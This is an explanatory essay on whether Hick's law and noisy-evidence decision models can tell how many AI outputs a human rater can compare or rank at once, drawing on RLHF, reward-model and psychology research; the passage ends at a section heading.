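# Hick's law and the number of AI outputs a human rater can judge

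## What Hick's law says and what raters of AI outputs do

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs, partly to measure quality and partly to train the next version. They have to decide how many outputs one person can judge together before the judgments become too slow or too unreliable to use. Developers have asked raters to compare two texts, to pick one of four, and to rank as many as nine. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) asked professional translators for the largest number of machine translations they could annotate at once, and the answers were 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

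Hick's law is psychology's best-known account of how extra options slow a person's choice. The British psychologist William Edmund Hick published it in 1952, and many writers call it the Hick–Hyman law because the American psychologist Ray Hyman extended it a year later. Both men measured how fast people react to lamps. No experiment seems to have tested the law on people who judge AI outputs, so applying it to them is extrapolation. The evidence about raters comes from studies with other aims.

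### Lamps, keys and bits

In a choice reaction task, a person sits in front of ten lamps with one finger on each of ten keys. When a lamp lights up, the person presses the matching key. The time from the light to the start of the press is the choice reaction time. The person has already learned which key goes with which lamp, so the only uncertainty is which lamp will light. Responses are fastest with a single lamp and get slower as lamps are added, even though only one lights at a time.

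Hick's law says how much slower. For n equally likely lamps, the mean reaction time T is

T = a + b log₂ n

The constant a is the time that doesn't depend on n, such as for registering the light and starting to move the finger. The slope b is the extra time for each additional bit of uncertainty.

A bit is the information a person gains on learning which of two equally likely possibilities is the true one. Two lamps make for one bit of uncertainty, four lamps for two bits and eight lamps for three, which is also the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to find the right lamp by halving the set each time. If some lamps light more often than others, the uncertainty shrinks, and a more general quantity called entropy takes the place of log₂ n:

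H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of lamp i. Suppose one of four lamps lights half the time, another a quarter of the time, and the other two an eighth of the time each. The entropy is then 1.75 bits, compared with 2 bits for four equally likely lamps, so the law predicts a slightly faster average response.

Reaction time in Hick's lamp-and-key task rises by about 200 milliseconds per bit, according to *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?* (Liu, Gori and colleagues, 2020), a review of how designers of computer interfaces use the law. At that rate, each doubling of the number of keys adds 0.2 seconds, so going from four keys to eight adds as much time as going from two to four.

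Hick's own version used log₂(n + 1). The extra 1 stands for the possibility that no lamp has lit, since the person must notice that there is a signal as well as identify it. Hick found that this version fitted the measurements better. The practical difference is small. With the same slope, the two steps above would add about 0.15 and 0.17 seconds.

Neither version contains a maximum n. Each additional option adds less time than the one before. By the simple formula, the third key adds 117 milliseconds, the tenth adds 30, and the hundredth would add about 3. Liu and colleagues report that the relationship holds from 1 bit to about 3 or 4 bits (two to sixteen equally likely signals), and that beyond this range people are usually faster than the law predicts. The formula is therefore unreliable for a hundred keys, but its error is usually to overestimate the time. Hick's law doesn't provide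 a cutoff to support the claim that a rater can cope with four outputs but not nine.

### Why people judge outputs, and in what form

Developers collect human judgments because nobody has managed to express what makes an answer helpful or well put as a formula a computer could optimize. Lambert (2025) gives a practical reason as well in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. AI models now supply some of this feedback, but the leading laboratories don't disclose how much. According to Lambert, those laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

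The judgments do their work through a reward model, a second AI model that learns to predict which outputs people prefer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the procedure that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. Their reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the numbers so that the gap between two responses matches the chance that a person prefers one to the other:

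P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, and a gap of 2 means 88 percent. The chance depends only on the gap, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it.

Once the reward model is trained, the language model generates new responses and the reward model scores them in place of human raters. A training algorithm then shifts the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, about 40 contractors ranked responses to some 33,000 prompts, and the last stage of training used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. A careless ranking can therefore do more harm than its share of the data suggests, because the reward model may learn the mistake and then reward it in responses that no rater sees.

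Raters judge outputs in four main formats. They can rate one output by itself, for instance on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). They can compare two, which is the usual way to collect preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of such comparisons, three to five people independently rated one response in each pair as "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, and could also reject both. Developers often discard these grades and keep only which response was preferred.

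Raters can also pick the best of n responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed people in five countries four responses to each prompt and asked them to choose a favorite. They note that studies of this kind usually show at most four. From each choice, the developer learns that one response beat the other three, but not how those three compare.

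In a full ranking, the rater puts all n outputs in order. The order implies n(n−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to rank four to nine responses to collect comparisons faster.

How many outputs appear on the screen and what the rater must do with them are separate decisions. The translators whom Zouhar and colleagues hired saw up to four translations side by side, marked the errors in each and scored each separately, but did not rank them. A person might be able to score four texts this way but struggle to rank them, or the reverse, so a limit found for one format may not apply to another.

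### How judging differs from pressing keys

The person at the lamps and the rater both choose among n things, but their tasks are very different. To begin with, the person already knows the lamps and can identify one at a glance, whereas the rater has never seen the texts before and has to read them to find out what they contain.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, got an unusually close look at that work. They blurred the text on the screen so that raters had to uncover it with the mouse, and recorded where the mouse went while 300 people compared pairs of chatbot responses. A prompt and its two responses averaged 356 words together. In 54 percent of trials the rater went back to a part already read, most often the response that eventually won. Raters also skipped a good deal, mainly toward the ends of responses and especially in the one they rejected,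 so many of them had apparently decided before they finished. They spent roughly a third of a second per word. The mouse probably slowed them down, as some participants complained, but the comparison with the lamps is still striking: one more word cost a rater more time than doubling the number of keys cost Hick.

Every lamp has one correct key, so an experimenter can count errors, but a rater's choice is mostly a matter of judgment. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. Researchers can usually measure agreement instead, meaning how often two raters, or one rater on two occasions, give the same judgment. The contractors who produced Ouyang and colleagues' training data agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. De Langis and colleagues found much weaker agreement, 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and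 1 is perfect. People do not always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their own comparisons three days later, and their "slightly better" verdicts were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones.

Agreement measures consistency, and raters can agree on the worse answer. A few studies address this by building in a right answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026), for instance, deliberately varied the quality of legal texts, so raters' choices could be checked against the text known to be better. Most preference data can't be checked this way.

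Judging AI outputs takes orders of magnitude longer than reacting to the signals used in tests of Hick's law. People seldom take longer than a second to react to a lamp or similar signal, however many signals there are. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators averaged just under a minute per item when they judged how helpful or harmless a response was. The translators in Zouhar and colleagues' main experiment needed 54 to 78 seconds for each translated paragraph. The legal comparisons in *JudgmentBench* took a median of nearly two minutes, and scoring with a rubric (a checklist of criteria) took almost five.

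Rating time rises quickly with longer texts. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators read two stories of about 500 words and rated them on six dimensions. The fastest annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair, and the slowest took 418, nearly four times as long. The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) needed 45 to 50 minutes to read and rank three research reports.

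Hick's 0.2 seconds per bit is well under 1 percent of even the quickest of these judgments, and far smaller than the ordinary differences between raters, so it is too small to matter here. If Hick's law has any bearing on raters, it would have to be through the shape of its curve, with judging time rising by the same amount each time the number of outputs doubles, or through whatever produces that shape.

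People disagree about what produces Hick's law and what it implies for raters. Hick thought people take in information at a fixed rate, so every doubling of the options would add the same amount of time. Later modelers of decision-making derive the logarithm from noisy evidence. On their account, a person needs more evidence to keep errors rare when there are more options, so a rater who doesn't slow down will make more errors. Liu and colleagues confine the law to trained responses to known signals, which would mean it doesn't apply to reading and comparing texts. Some designers of rating tasks argue for showing more outputs at once, because the rater reads the prompt only once and a single ranking yields many comparisons.

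## The view that people choose at a fixed rate of information

Hick explained the law with information theory, the mathematics of communication that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Shannon showed how to measure the information in a message, and that any channel, such as a telephone line, has a maximum rate at which it can carry information reliably, called its capacity. Hick treated the person at the lamps as a channel, with the light as input and the key press as output. On this view, the time between them depends on how many bits the person has to transmit, so a fixed rate would produce the logarithmic curve.

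This view is appealing because it explains why reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of choices, and because the explanation leads to predictions that don't involve adding lamps. Hick and Hyman tested several of them.

### Hick's two tests

Decades before Hick, Merkel showed in 1885 that reaction time rises smoothly with the number of alternatives. In 1934 Blank proposed that the curve was logarithmic, but didn't say why. Liu and colleagues think Hick's contribution was the explanation, so describing his work as Merkel's experiment with a logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis would miss the point.

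In Hick's experiments, a device lit one of the lamps at random every five seconds, and a moving strip of paper recorded the lamp and the response. Hick was the only participant in the first experiment. After more than 8,000 practice trials, he responded to sets of 2 to 10 lamps and discarded the trials in which he pressed the wrong key. In the remaining trials, the key always identified the lamp, so each response removed all uncertainty about which lamp had lit.

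The times fitted log₂(n + 1), and Hick concluded that the time people take is proportional to the information they extract. Taken literally, this means the constant a in the formula is zero. A single lamp counts as one bit (it has lit or it hasn't), three lamps as two bits and seven lamps as three, so a person should take three times as long with seven lamps as with one.

Many processes could produce a curve of the right shape, so the curve is weak evidence for a fixed rate. The second experiment was a better test. Hick and another trained participant deliberately responded so fast that they pressed wrong keys, and this time Hick kept the errors in the data. If people take in information at a fixed rate, those who hurry should lose information in proportion to the time they save.

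To check this, Hick had to work out how much information the hurried responses still carried. The method starts with a table of how often each key followed each lamp. From the table one can calculate the uncertainty that remains about the lamp when one knows only which key the person pressed. This remainder is called the equivocation. The transmitted information is what is left after subtracting it:

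transmitted information = H(lamp) − H(lamp, given the key)

Suppose there are four equally likely lamps, and the person presses the right key 90 percent of the time and spreads the errors evenly over the other three. The initial uncertainty about the lamp is 2 bits and the equivocation is 0.63 bits, so the responses transmit 1.37 bits. Faultless responses to a hypothetical 2.6 lamps would transmit the same amount. Hick called this equivalent number the degree of choice, nₑ.

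When Hick put nₑ in place of n, the same formula fitted the hurried trials. At 0.2 seconds per bit, the person in the example should save about an eighth of a second by making those errors. This prediction is much more specific than the claim that haste causes mistakes, and it is the main reason the results suggested a constant rate. However, the evidence was limited because it came from two people, one of whom had proposed the idea.

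### Hyman's three kinds of uncertainty

Hyman tested the view more thoroughly in 1953. Participants called out a word for each lamp instead of pressing a key, and each made over 15,000 responses in three months. If uncertainty causes the delay, its source shouldn't matter, so Hyman varied the uncertainty in three ways.

Hyman varied the uncertainty about which lamp would light in three ways. He changed the number of lamps, as Hick had done. He also kept the number the same and made some lamps light more often than others. Finally, he introduced rules about the order of the lamps. If lamp D always follows lamp B, for example, a person who has just seen B has no uncertainty about the next signal, even though all the lamps are still there.

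The best evidence for this view is that average reaction time rose in a straight line with entropy whichever method Hyman used to vary it. If people were slower with more lamps only because they had to search a longer list of responses, changing the probabilities or the order would have made little difference.

Hyman also found that people respond faster to the more common signals in a set. A signal with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, often called its surprisal. If one lamp lights half the time and another an eighth of the time, the common lamp carries 1 bit and the rare one 3 bits. Entropy is the average surprisal over the whole series.

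### Where the rate stops being fixed

Later experiments found exceptions to the straight line, both within and outside its usual range of 1 to 3 or 4 bits. Fitts, Peterson and Wolpe reported in 1963 that people respond to very improbable signals faster than the law predicts. But Pollack found that the line continued to about 10 bits, or roughly a thousand equally likely alternatives, when people named words. The range over which the line holds therefore depends heavily on the task. So does its slope, which practice and a natural match between signal and response can bring close to zero.

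Fitts also found a limit to Hick's exchange of time for accuracy. In results published in 1966, once equivocation passed about 0.6 bits, people lost information through errors faster than they gained it by responding sooner. Equivocation reaches that level in the four-lamp example above, with errors on 10 percent of trials. With two equally likely lamps, it does so with errors on about 15 percent of trials. Beyond that level, people who hurry more transmit fewer bits per second, so the rate is no longer constant.

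The rate is also hard to connect with any known limit of the nervous system. A slope of 200 milliseconds per bit means five bits per second. Estimates of how much information a single neuron can carry, reviewed in Sayood's *Information Theory and Cognition* (2018), range from 3 to about 4,000 bits per second, depending on how researchers assume neurons encode it. Nobody has measured a capacity independently and then used it to predict Hick's slope.

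### Miller's limit is a different one

Hick's law contains no number like the "seven, plus or minus two" things that people are said to be able to handle. That phrase comes from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller, which applied the same mathematics to a different question. Part of the article concerned absolute judgment, in which a person meets one stimulus at a time and assigns it to a category, such as one of ten loudness levels for a sound. With few categories, people make almost no errors. As the number of categories grows, the information their answers convey about the stimulus levels off at the equivalent of about seven categories, and more time doesn't remove the limit.

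Laming (2010), *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, reports an experiment in which listeners identified ten sound levels from 68 to 86 decibels, spaced 2 decibels apart. They chose the right level in 52 percent of 1,720 trials, and most of their errors were off by one step. Identifying all ten levels perfectly would transmit about 3.3 bits. By the calculation Hick used, the responses transmitted about 1.65 bits, roughly the same as identifying three levels perfectly. The close spacing made the task hard.

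As the number of stimuli grows, people take longer to respond in Hick's task but make more errors in Miller's. Miller's stimuli are hard to tell apart without a reference, unlike the lamps in Hick's task, which are easy to tell apart.

If Miller's limit applies to raters at all, it should limit how many grades they can use consistently when they grade one output by itself. A scale from 1 to 5 would be well within the limit, and a scale from 1 to 100 far beyond it. A rater with several outputs on the screen can check them against each other, so the limit wouldn't mean that a rater can compare only seven.

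### What the view predicts for raters

The fixed-rate view applies to raters only if deciding between texts resembles identifying which lamp has lit up, and no one has shown that it does. The predictions below are therefore extrapolations, and they cover decision time but not reading time.

On this view, the time a rater takes to decide depends on how many different answers they could give. If there are *n* possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, a perfect answer carries log₂ *n* bits of information.

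| Task | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pick the better of two | 2 | 1 |
| Pick the best of four | 4 | 2 |
| Pick the best of nine | 9 | 3.2 |
| Rank four | 24 | 4.6 |
| Rank nine | 362,880 | 18.5 |

Apart from the constant a, picking the best of four should take twice as long as picking the better of two, and picking the best of nine about three times as long. Ranking should take much longer, because a rater who ranks nine outputs has to supply almost six times as much information as one who only picks the best.

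The full ranking still requires less information than separate comparisons. Judging each of the 36 pairs among nine outputs from scratch would require 36 bits. The ranking requires only 18.5 because many of the comparisons follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, the rater doesn't need to compare A and C.

The view also predicts that raters will choose faster when some outputs are more likely to win than others. If one system's output wins 70 percent of the time and three others win 10 percent each, the uncertainty is 1.36 bits instead of 2, so deciding should take about a third less time. The rater would have to know these odds and recognize which system wrote each text. Hyman's participants learned their odds over thousands of trials, but developers often hide the source of each output so that raters can't form such expectations.

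The view implies that raters under a fixed time limit make more errors when they judge more outputs, because the task then requires more bits than they can process in the time. It doesn't imply this for raters who can take as long as they need.

Fitts's finding is a reason for caution, because raters may work well past the point at which Hick's exchange no longer holds. If either output in a pair is equally likely to win, the 73 percent agreement in Ouyang and colleagues' study means that one rater's verdict removes only 0.16 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about another's. The remaining 0.84 bits can't be treated as equivocation, because some of the disagreements must reflect real differences in taste. Still, the agreement rate suggests that a rater's choice carries much less information than the number of options would imply, so the figures in the table are best read as upper limits.

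### Does the law support offering fewer options?

Designers of websites and apps often take Hick's law to mean that they should give people fewer options. Laws of UX, a website of design principles, tells designers to "minimize choices when response times are critical" and to break complex tasks into smaller steps. Its version of the law is that decisions take longer as choices become more numerous and complex, although Hick's formula has no term for complexity. A developer who followed this advice might have raters compare AI outputs in a series of pairs instead of eight at once.

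Liu and colleagues tested the rule by applying Hick's law literally to an imagined website that sells 32 cars. They compared three designs for a visitor who wants one of the cars.

If all 32 cars are on one page, choosing takes a + b log₂ 32, or a + 5b.

If the designer spreads the cars at random over four pages of eight cars each, each page takes a + 3b. The right car is equally likely to be on any page, so the visitor goes through 2.5 pages on average, and the average total time is 2.5a + 7.5b.

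If the designer sorts the cars into four colors with eight cars each, the visitor first picks a color, which takes a + 2b, and then a car, which takes a + 3b. The total is 2a + 5b.

With 0.2 seconds for both a and b, the single page is fastest at 1.2 seconds, followed by the color menu at 1.4 and the random pages at 2.0. Sorting by color still requires 2 + 3 = 5 bits, but it adds the constant a twice, and every further level of menu would add another a. The random pages are worse because the visitor spends time on pages that don't have the car. With four pages, this holds for any collection of more than about ten items.

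The same arithmetic applies to a developer who wants the best of eight outputs. A single choice among eight would take a + 3b. A knockout tournament in pairs would take 7a + 7b, because each comparison eliminates only one output and seven must be eliminated. The tournament's 7 bits include information about the losers, but a developer who wants only the winner needs just 3 bits.

So if Hick's law did govern the task, it would be an argument for showing more outputs together. However, Liu and colleagues don't recommend putting every item on one page, and they note that the result goes against common sense. They conclude that the law can't justify the rule, and that designers need to know how time really grows in their particular task.

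Splitting an unsorted set into smaller ones wastes time if each additional item adds less time than the one before, as with a logarithm, and saves time if each adds more. For example, a person who compared every item with every other would have to compare 496 pairs in a set of 32, but only 112 in four sets of eight. If the person instead inspects items one by one and each takes the same time, splitting an unsorted set makes no difference, apart from the overhead of each new page. Sorted categories help because the person can skip most of the items.

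Raters can't use the last option, because nobody can sort outputs by quality before someone has judged them. Splitting a set also loses comparisons, a loss that the car example doesn't include. A set of eight outputs contains 28 pairs, while two sets of four contain 12. Splitting saves the rater work partly by omitting the 16 comparisons between the two sets, which the developer may need.

Showing raters fewer outputs may still be good advice, but it would need evidence that the time raters take grows faster than the number of outputs, or that raters become less accurate as that number grows.

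### Laming's objection

The psychologist Donald Laming thought that Hick's law doesn't follow from Shannon's theory. He accepted that a person who presses keys in response to lights is a communication system. But Hick's argument also requires this system to run at or near its maximum capacity, and Laming wrote that this idea "will not wash".

The difficulty is that a channel gets close to its capacity only with efficient coding, which generally means coding many signals together. If each signal lights one of three equally likely lamps, it carries log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58. Someone who identifies the lamp with yes-or-no questions, one signal at a time, needs one question if the first guess is right and two otherwise, for an average of about 1.67. Waiting for five signals and treating them as a single message lowers the average to 1.6 questions per signal, because there are 243 possible messages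 and eight questions can tell up to 256 apart. Longer messages bring the average even closer to 1.58.

The logarithm in Shannon's theory describes what an ideal code achieves over long messages. A person in Hick's experiment must respond to each lamp before the next one lights, so they can't encode many signals together. The logarithm therefore doesn't explain how long someone takes to respond to a single light.

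People would probably be bad at such coding even if the task allowed it, because they lose track of signals too quickly to collect them into long messages. *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* describes a 1958 experiment by Kirchner in which people responded either to the current signal or to one that had appeared a few steps earlier. Students were right every time with the current signal, 93 percent of the time when responding two signals late, and 70 percent of the time when responding three late. Older people's accuracy fell to 52 percent at two signals late.

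Another assumption of Shannon's theory that fits raters badly is that all errors matter equally. A rater who picks the second-best of nine outputs makes a much smaller mistake than one who picks the worst, but a count of exact hits and misses records both as misses.

Objections of this kind were common. Sayood describes a burst of work on information theory in psychology during the 1950s, then a backlash that stopped most of it. Shannon had warned against applying the theory indiscriminately. One problem Sayood identifies is that the theory deals with whole collections of messages, while a person has to deal with the particular message in front of them.

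### A reply without efficient coding

Christie, Johnson and Schrater (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior*, agree that Laming found a flaw in Hick's argument. They think the information-theoretic approach can still work, because the efficiency can come from how the receiver interprets the signal instead of from the code.

The computer model has a group of simulated neurons, one for each possible message. All of them fire at random, on average 10 times a second. To send a message, the model raises the firing rate of the matching neuron by 18 spikes per second. A decoder counts the spikes and keeps updating the probability of each message, starting from an estimate of how common each message is. When the remaining entropy falls to 0.5 bits, the decoder stops and picks the most probable message. The model sends one message at a time and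 never groups them.

Christie and colleagues ran 2,000 transmissions for each number of possible messages, and the average decoding time rose with the logarithm of that number, as in Hick's data. The model also reproduced Hyman's result. When some messages were more common than others and the decoder was given their true frequencies, it decoded the common ones faster because it needed fewer spikes to identify a message that was already likely. This advantage disappeared if the decoder was wrongly set to treat all messages as equally common. Decoding time therefore depends on the receiver's own uncertainty, which may not match the true frequencies. Christie and colleagues suggest that Hick needed so much practice because someone new to the task may respond as though there were more possibilities than the ten lamps.

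The model shows that the logarithm can arise without elaborate coding, but it doesn't establish that the brain works this way. Christie and colleagues searched for settings that produced results resembling human data, and they have not yet compared the model's fit with that of its competitors.

Their reply also gives up part of Hick's claim. In the model, information arrives more and more slowly during a decision, because the first spikes remove a lot of uncertainty and later ones remove less and less. A constant rate appears only in averages compared across tasks with different numbers of messages. The time is spent collecting enough evidence from noisy signals to be confident of the answer.

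## The view that the logarithm comes from noisy evidence

Christie and colleagues' decoder is one of many evidence accumulation models. In these models, noisy evidence for each option builds up until one option reaches a threshold, and the person then chooses it. Psychologists have used such models since the 1960s to explain how people trade speed for accuracy. Usher, Olami and McClelland (2002), in *Hick's Law in a Stochastic Race Model with Speed–Accuracy Tradeoff*, showed that one of the simplest produces Hick's law, although it sets no limit on how fast a person takes in information.

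In this view, adding wrong options makes it more likely that at least one of them has, by chance, more support than the right one at any given moment. People who want to stay as accurate as before have to wait for more evidence, and the extra wait grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

### A race between noisy totals

Suppose the first of n lamps has lit. The model has a running total of support for each lamp, called an accumulator, and every total starts at zero. In each short interval dt, the total for lamp i changes by

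dxᵢ = Iᵢ dt + ε √dt

Here Iᵢ is the drift, or steady support, and ε is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The drift is 1 for the lamp that lit and 0 for the others. The correct total therefore rises by 1 per unit of time on average, while the other totals fluctuate with no average change. The person responds when any total reaches the threshold h.

Waiting improves accuracy because drift adds up faster than noise. After 1 unit of time, the correct total averages 1 and the noise in each total has a standard deviation of 1, so a wrong total is often ahead. After 9 units, the correct total averages 9 and the standard deviation is only 3.

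A higher threshold makes errors rarer and responses slower. With a drift of 1, the total for the correct option takes h units of time on average to reach a threshold of h. Usher and colleagues found that the mean response time stays close to h when several accumulators race, so response time grows with n in the same way as the threshold.

The model treats all wrong options as equally different from the right one. Usher and colleagues consider this a fair approximation for digits or words. It is a poor approximation for Laming's ten sound levels, because a listener is much more likely to confuse neighboring levels than distant ones.

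### How much the threshold has to rise

For a drift of 1, the chance that the correct total gets to the threshold first is approximately

P ≈ [erf(√(h/2))]ⁿ⁻¹

The error function, erf, is a standard function that rises from 0 toward 1. In this formula, erf(√(h/2)) is the chance that one wrong total has not reached the threshold by time h, when the correct total typically reaches it. Each of the n − 1 wrong totals has its own noise, so the chance that none of them has reached the threshold by then is erf(√(h/2)) raised to the power n − 1.

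With two options, a threshold of 4.2 gives 96 percent accuracy. If the person keeps that threshold with four options, the correct total has to beat three wrong ones, and accuracy falls to 0.96³, or 88 percent. With eight options it falls to 0.96⁷, or 75 percent. To stay at 96 percent, the person needs a threshold of about 6.1 for four options, 7.6 for eight and 9.0 for sixteen. Successive doublings therefore add 1.9, 1.5 and 1.4, which are nearly the equal steps of a true logarithm.

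The logarithm arises because the chance that a wrong total reaches the threshold h by luck shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−h/2). With n − 1 wrong totals, the expected number that reach it is about (n − 1)e^(−h/2). When n − 1 doubles, the person can hold that number steady by adding a constant to h.

The approximation slightly overstates accuracy. For the exact model, Usher and colleagues give the threshold h = 2.4 + 2 log₂ n, which is 4.4, 6.4 and 8.4 for two, four and eight options and keeps accuracy between 95 and 96 percent. They use base 2 in the text but write only "log n" in one caption. Base 2 is correct, because with natural logarithms accuracy would fall to about 91 percent for eight options.

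The rule adds 2 units of time per doubling, which matches Hick's 200 milliseconds per bit if one unit is a tenth of a second. But the model doesn't predict that slope, which depends on how strong the evidence is. If the drift is half as large, the threshold has to be twice as high for the same accuracy, and the correct option's total climbs half as fast, so the response takes four times as long. Harder comparisons should therefore have a much steeper slope. A rater's slope could be many seconds per bit, so the small size of Hick's figure is no reason to dismiss the law for raters.

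### When the time is fixed

Sometimes the person can't choose how long to wait. An experimenter may demand an answer at a set moment, or a rater may give every task the same two minutes. Usher and colleagues assume that the person then picks the option with the highest total, and errors increase with the number of options.

What matters in this case is discriminability, written d′, which is the gap between the average impressions made by a better and a worse option, in units of the noise in one impression. In the race model d′ is the drift times √t, so doubling it takes four times as long. With one better option and n − 1 equally worse ones, the chance of picking the better one is

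P(n) = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹ dz

Here z is the strength of the impression the better option happens to make, and φ(z − d′) is how likely that strength is. Φ(z) is the chance that one worse option makes a weaker impression, and raising it to the power n − 1 gives the chance that they all do. The integral adds up the product of these two terms, φ(z − d′) and Φ(z)ⁿ⁻¹, over every possible z.

With d′ = 1, the formula gives these values:

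| Options | Correct by guessing | Correct with d′ = 1 | Information in the choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 50% | 76% | 0.21 bits |
| 4 | 25% | 55% | 0.30 bits |
| 8 | 12.5% | 38.5% | 0.31 bits |

Someone who picks the better of two options 76 percent of the time would pick the best of eight less than 40 percent of the time, if they had equally good evidence about each option. That accuracy with two options corresponds to a d′ of about 1, which is plausible for raters of AI outputs because 76 percent is close to the 73 percent agreement among OpenAI's contractors, though raters can agree and still be wrong.

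The last column uses Hick's measure of transmitted information. A choice among eight carries about as much information as a choice among four, even though it is wrong more often. Usher and colleagues found that, for short viewing times, information rises almost linearly with time, at similar rates for three, four and five options and somewhat more slowly for two. Hick saw the same straight line in the hurried trials and took it as a sign of a fixed rate. The race model produces this line from noise alone, but only at first, because information levels off as it approaches log₂ n.

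The integral also gives the extra time people need to avoid the loss of accuracy. To be right 76 percent of the time, they need about three times as long with four options as with two, and nearly five times as long with eight. Each doubling adds a similar amount of time, so Hick's law also holds at this much lower accuracy.

These figures can help in deciding whether to split a set of eight outputs into pairs. In a knockout tournament, the best output has to win three comparisons. If d′ is 1 each time and the rater starts each comparison afresh, it wins all three with probability 0.76³, or 44 percent, compared with 38.5 percent for a single choice among all eight. However, the tournament's seven comparisons require fourteen looks at an output, while the single choice requires eight. If the rater spreads fourteen looks evenly over all eight outputs, d′ rises to 1.32 and accuracy to 49 percent.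 In theory, noise by itself is therefore no reason to split the set, provided that the rater can keep eight impressions in mind.

### From lamps to quality

Hick's explanation assumes that a person works like a communication channel close to its capacity. The accumulation account assumes only that a person forms noisy impressions of the options and chooses whichever seems best. It doesn't require response keys or a trained link between signal and response. Usher and colleagues therefore attribute Hick's law to "the underlying statistics of the detection of signals in noise". A rater who compares texts is also trying to detect a signal in noise.

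The result doesn't depend on the details of the race. Caballero, Lepora and Gurney (2015), in *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes*, modeled a decision-maker who observes the intervals between nerve impulses and keeps updating the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule until one is probable enough. For a fixed low error rate, the average decision time again grows logarithmically, here with n − 1, the number of wrong hypotheses.

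Raters mostly choose by value, picking the output they think is best, and several later models cover such choices. In *Extending a biologically inspired model of choice* (2012), Bogacz, Usher and colleagues adapted accumulators to options that differ in value along several dimensions, as when one text is more accurate than another but harder to read. In *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* (2022), Baker, Griffith and Lepora penalized each error and each unit of time, then searched by simulation for the thresholds with the best average reward. They report that Hick's law follows from those thresholds, for choices by value as well as for perceptual ones. The slope and the constant a both change with the penalty for time relative to the penalty for errors.

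Not every model of choice by value gives a logarithm. In *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*, a group looks for an option that is both the best of n and good enough to accept, and the time it needs grows exponentially with n. The article also notes that, depending on the task, other researchers have found times that don't change with n or that rise in proportion to it.

Such variety arises partly because options differ in how strongly they compete. Bogacz and colleagues simulated a choice in which only two options had any support, as when a partly hidden letter could be either a P or an R. Their model used accumulators that inhibit one another and can't fall below zero, and they held the error rate at 10 percent. Decision time was the same whether there were two options in total or many, because the unsupported options' accumulators stayed near zero.

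They also simulated a task in which a person judges which way a cloud of dots is moving, with the possible directions spaced evenly around a circle. Adding directions brings the nearest wrong answers closer to the right one. With four directions, the cells tuned to the right one fire about 68 times a second and those tuned to its neighbors about 36 times. With ten directions, the cells tuned to the neighbors fire 58 times a second. Decision time rose steeply as a result.

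If raters work in a similar way, how close the outputs are in quality should matter as much as how many there are. Adding six clearly bad answers to two good ones might lengthen the decision by little more than the time it takes to read them. Eight answers from the same AI model are likely to be close in quality, so deciding among them could take much longer than Hick's law predicts.

The logarithm itself holds only if further reading gives the rater new evidence, the rater aims for the same accuracy whatever the number of outputs, and the evidence about all the outputs comes in at the same time. There are reasons to doubt each of these conditions.

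### When looking longer doesn't help

In the basic race, accuracy approaches 100 percent with time, so a rater who kept reading would eventually always pick the better text. Usher and colleagues acknowledge that this is wrong for easily confused options, since experiments in the 1970s showed that people keep making errors with them however long they look.

One of the two common ways to model this is to let the accumulators leak, so that old evidence fades while new evidence comes in. A rater has this problem if they have forgotten the start of a long answer by the time they finish the next one. People seem to differ in how they weight evidence over time. In an experiment that Bogacz and colleagues describe, some participants relied more on early evidence, others relied more on late evidence, and some weighted both equally.

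The other is to let the drift vary from one trial to the next. Sometimes a wrong option then has the highest drift, and looking longer makes the person surer of the wrong answer. This seems a good description of a rater who doesn't know that a confident claim is false, or who likes a certain style too much, since rereading the text wouldn't correct either mistake.

If the drift has an average advantage of μ for the better option, and each option's drift varies independently with standard deviation η, then after time t

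d′ = μ√t / √(1 + η²t)

As t grows, d′ levels off at μ/η. If that limit is 1, the accuracies in the table above, including the 38.5 percent for eight options, are the highest a rater can reach, however long they take.

A higher ceiling still changes how time grows with n. Suppose μ is 1 and a person who must choose at a set time wants to be right 96 percent of the time. Without a ceiling, the person needs about 6 units of time for two options, 9 for four and 12 for eight. With a ceiling of 4, the times are about 10, 22 and 45, so the time more than doubles each time the number of options doubles. With a ceiling of 3, the person can reach 96 percent with two options but never with four. Hick's law therefore holds only if a person can tell the options apart almost perfectly given enough time. People can do this with lamps, but it is doubtful that they can do it with two competent answers to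 the same question.

Raters who often disagree may be close to a ceiling of this kind, or they may have stopped reading too soon. One could test which by giving them more time with texts of known quality and checking whether they make fewer errors.

### Whether raters keep their accuracy constant

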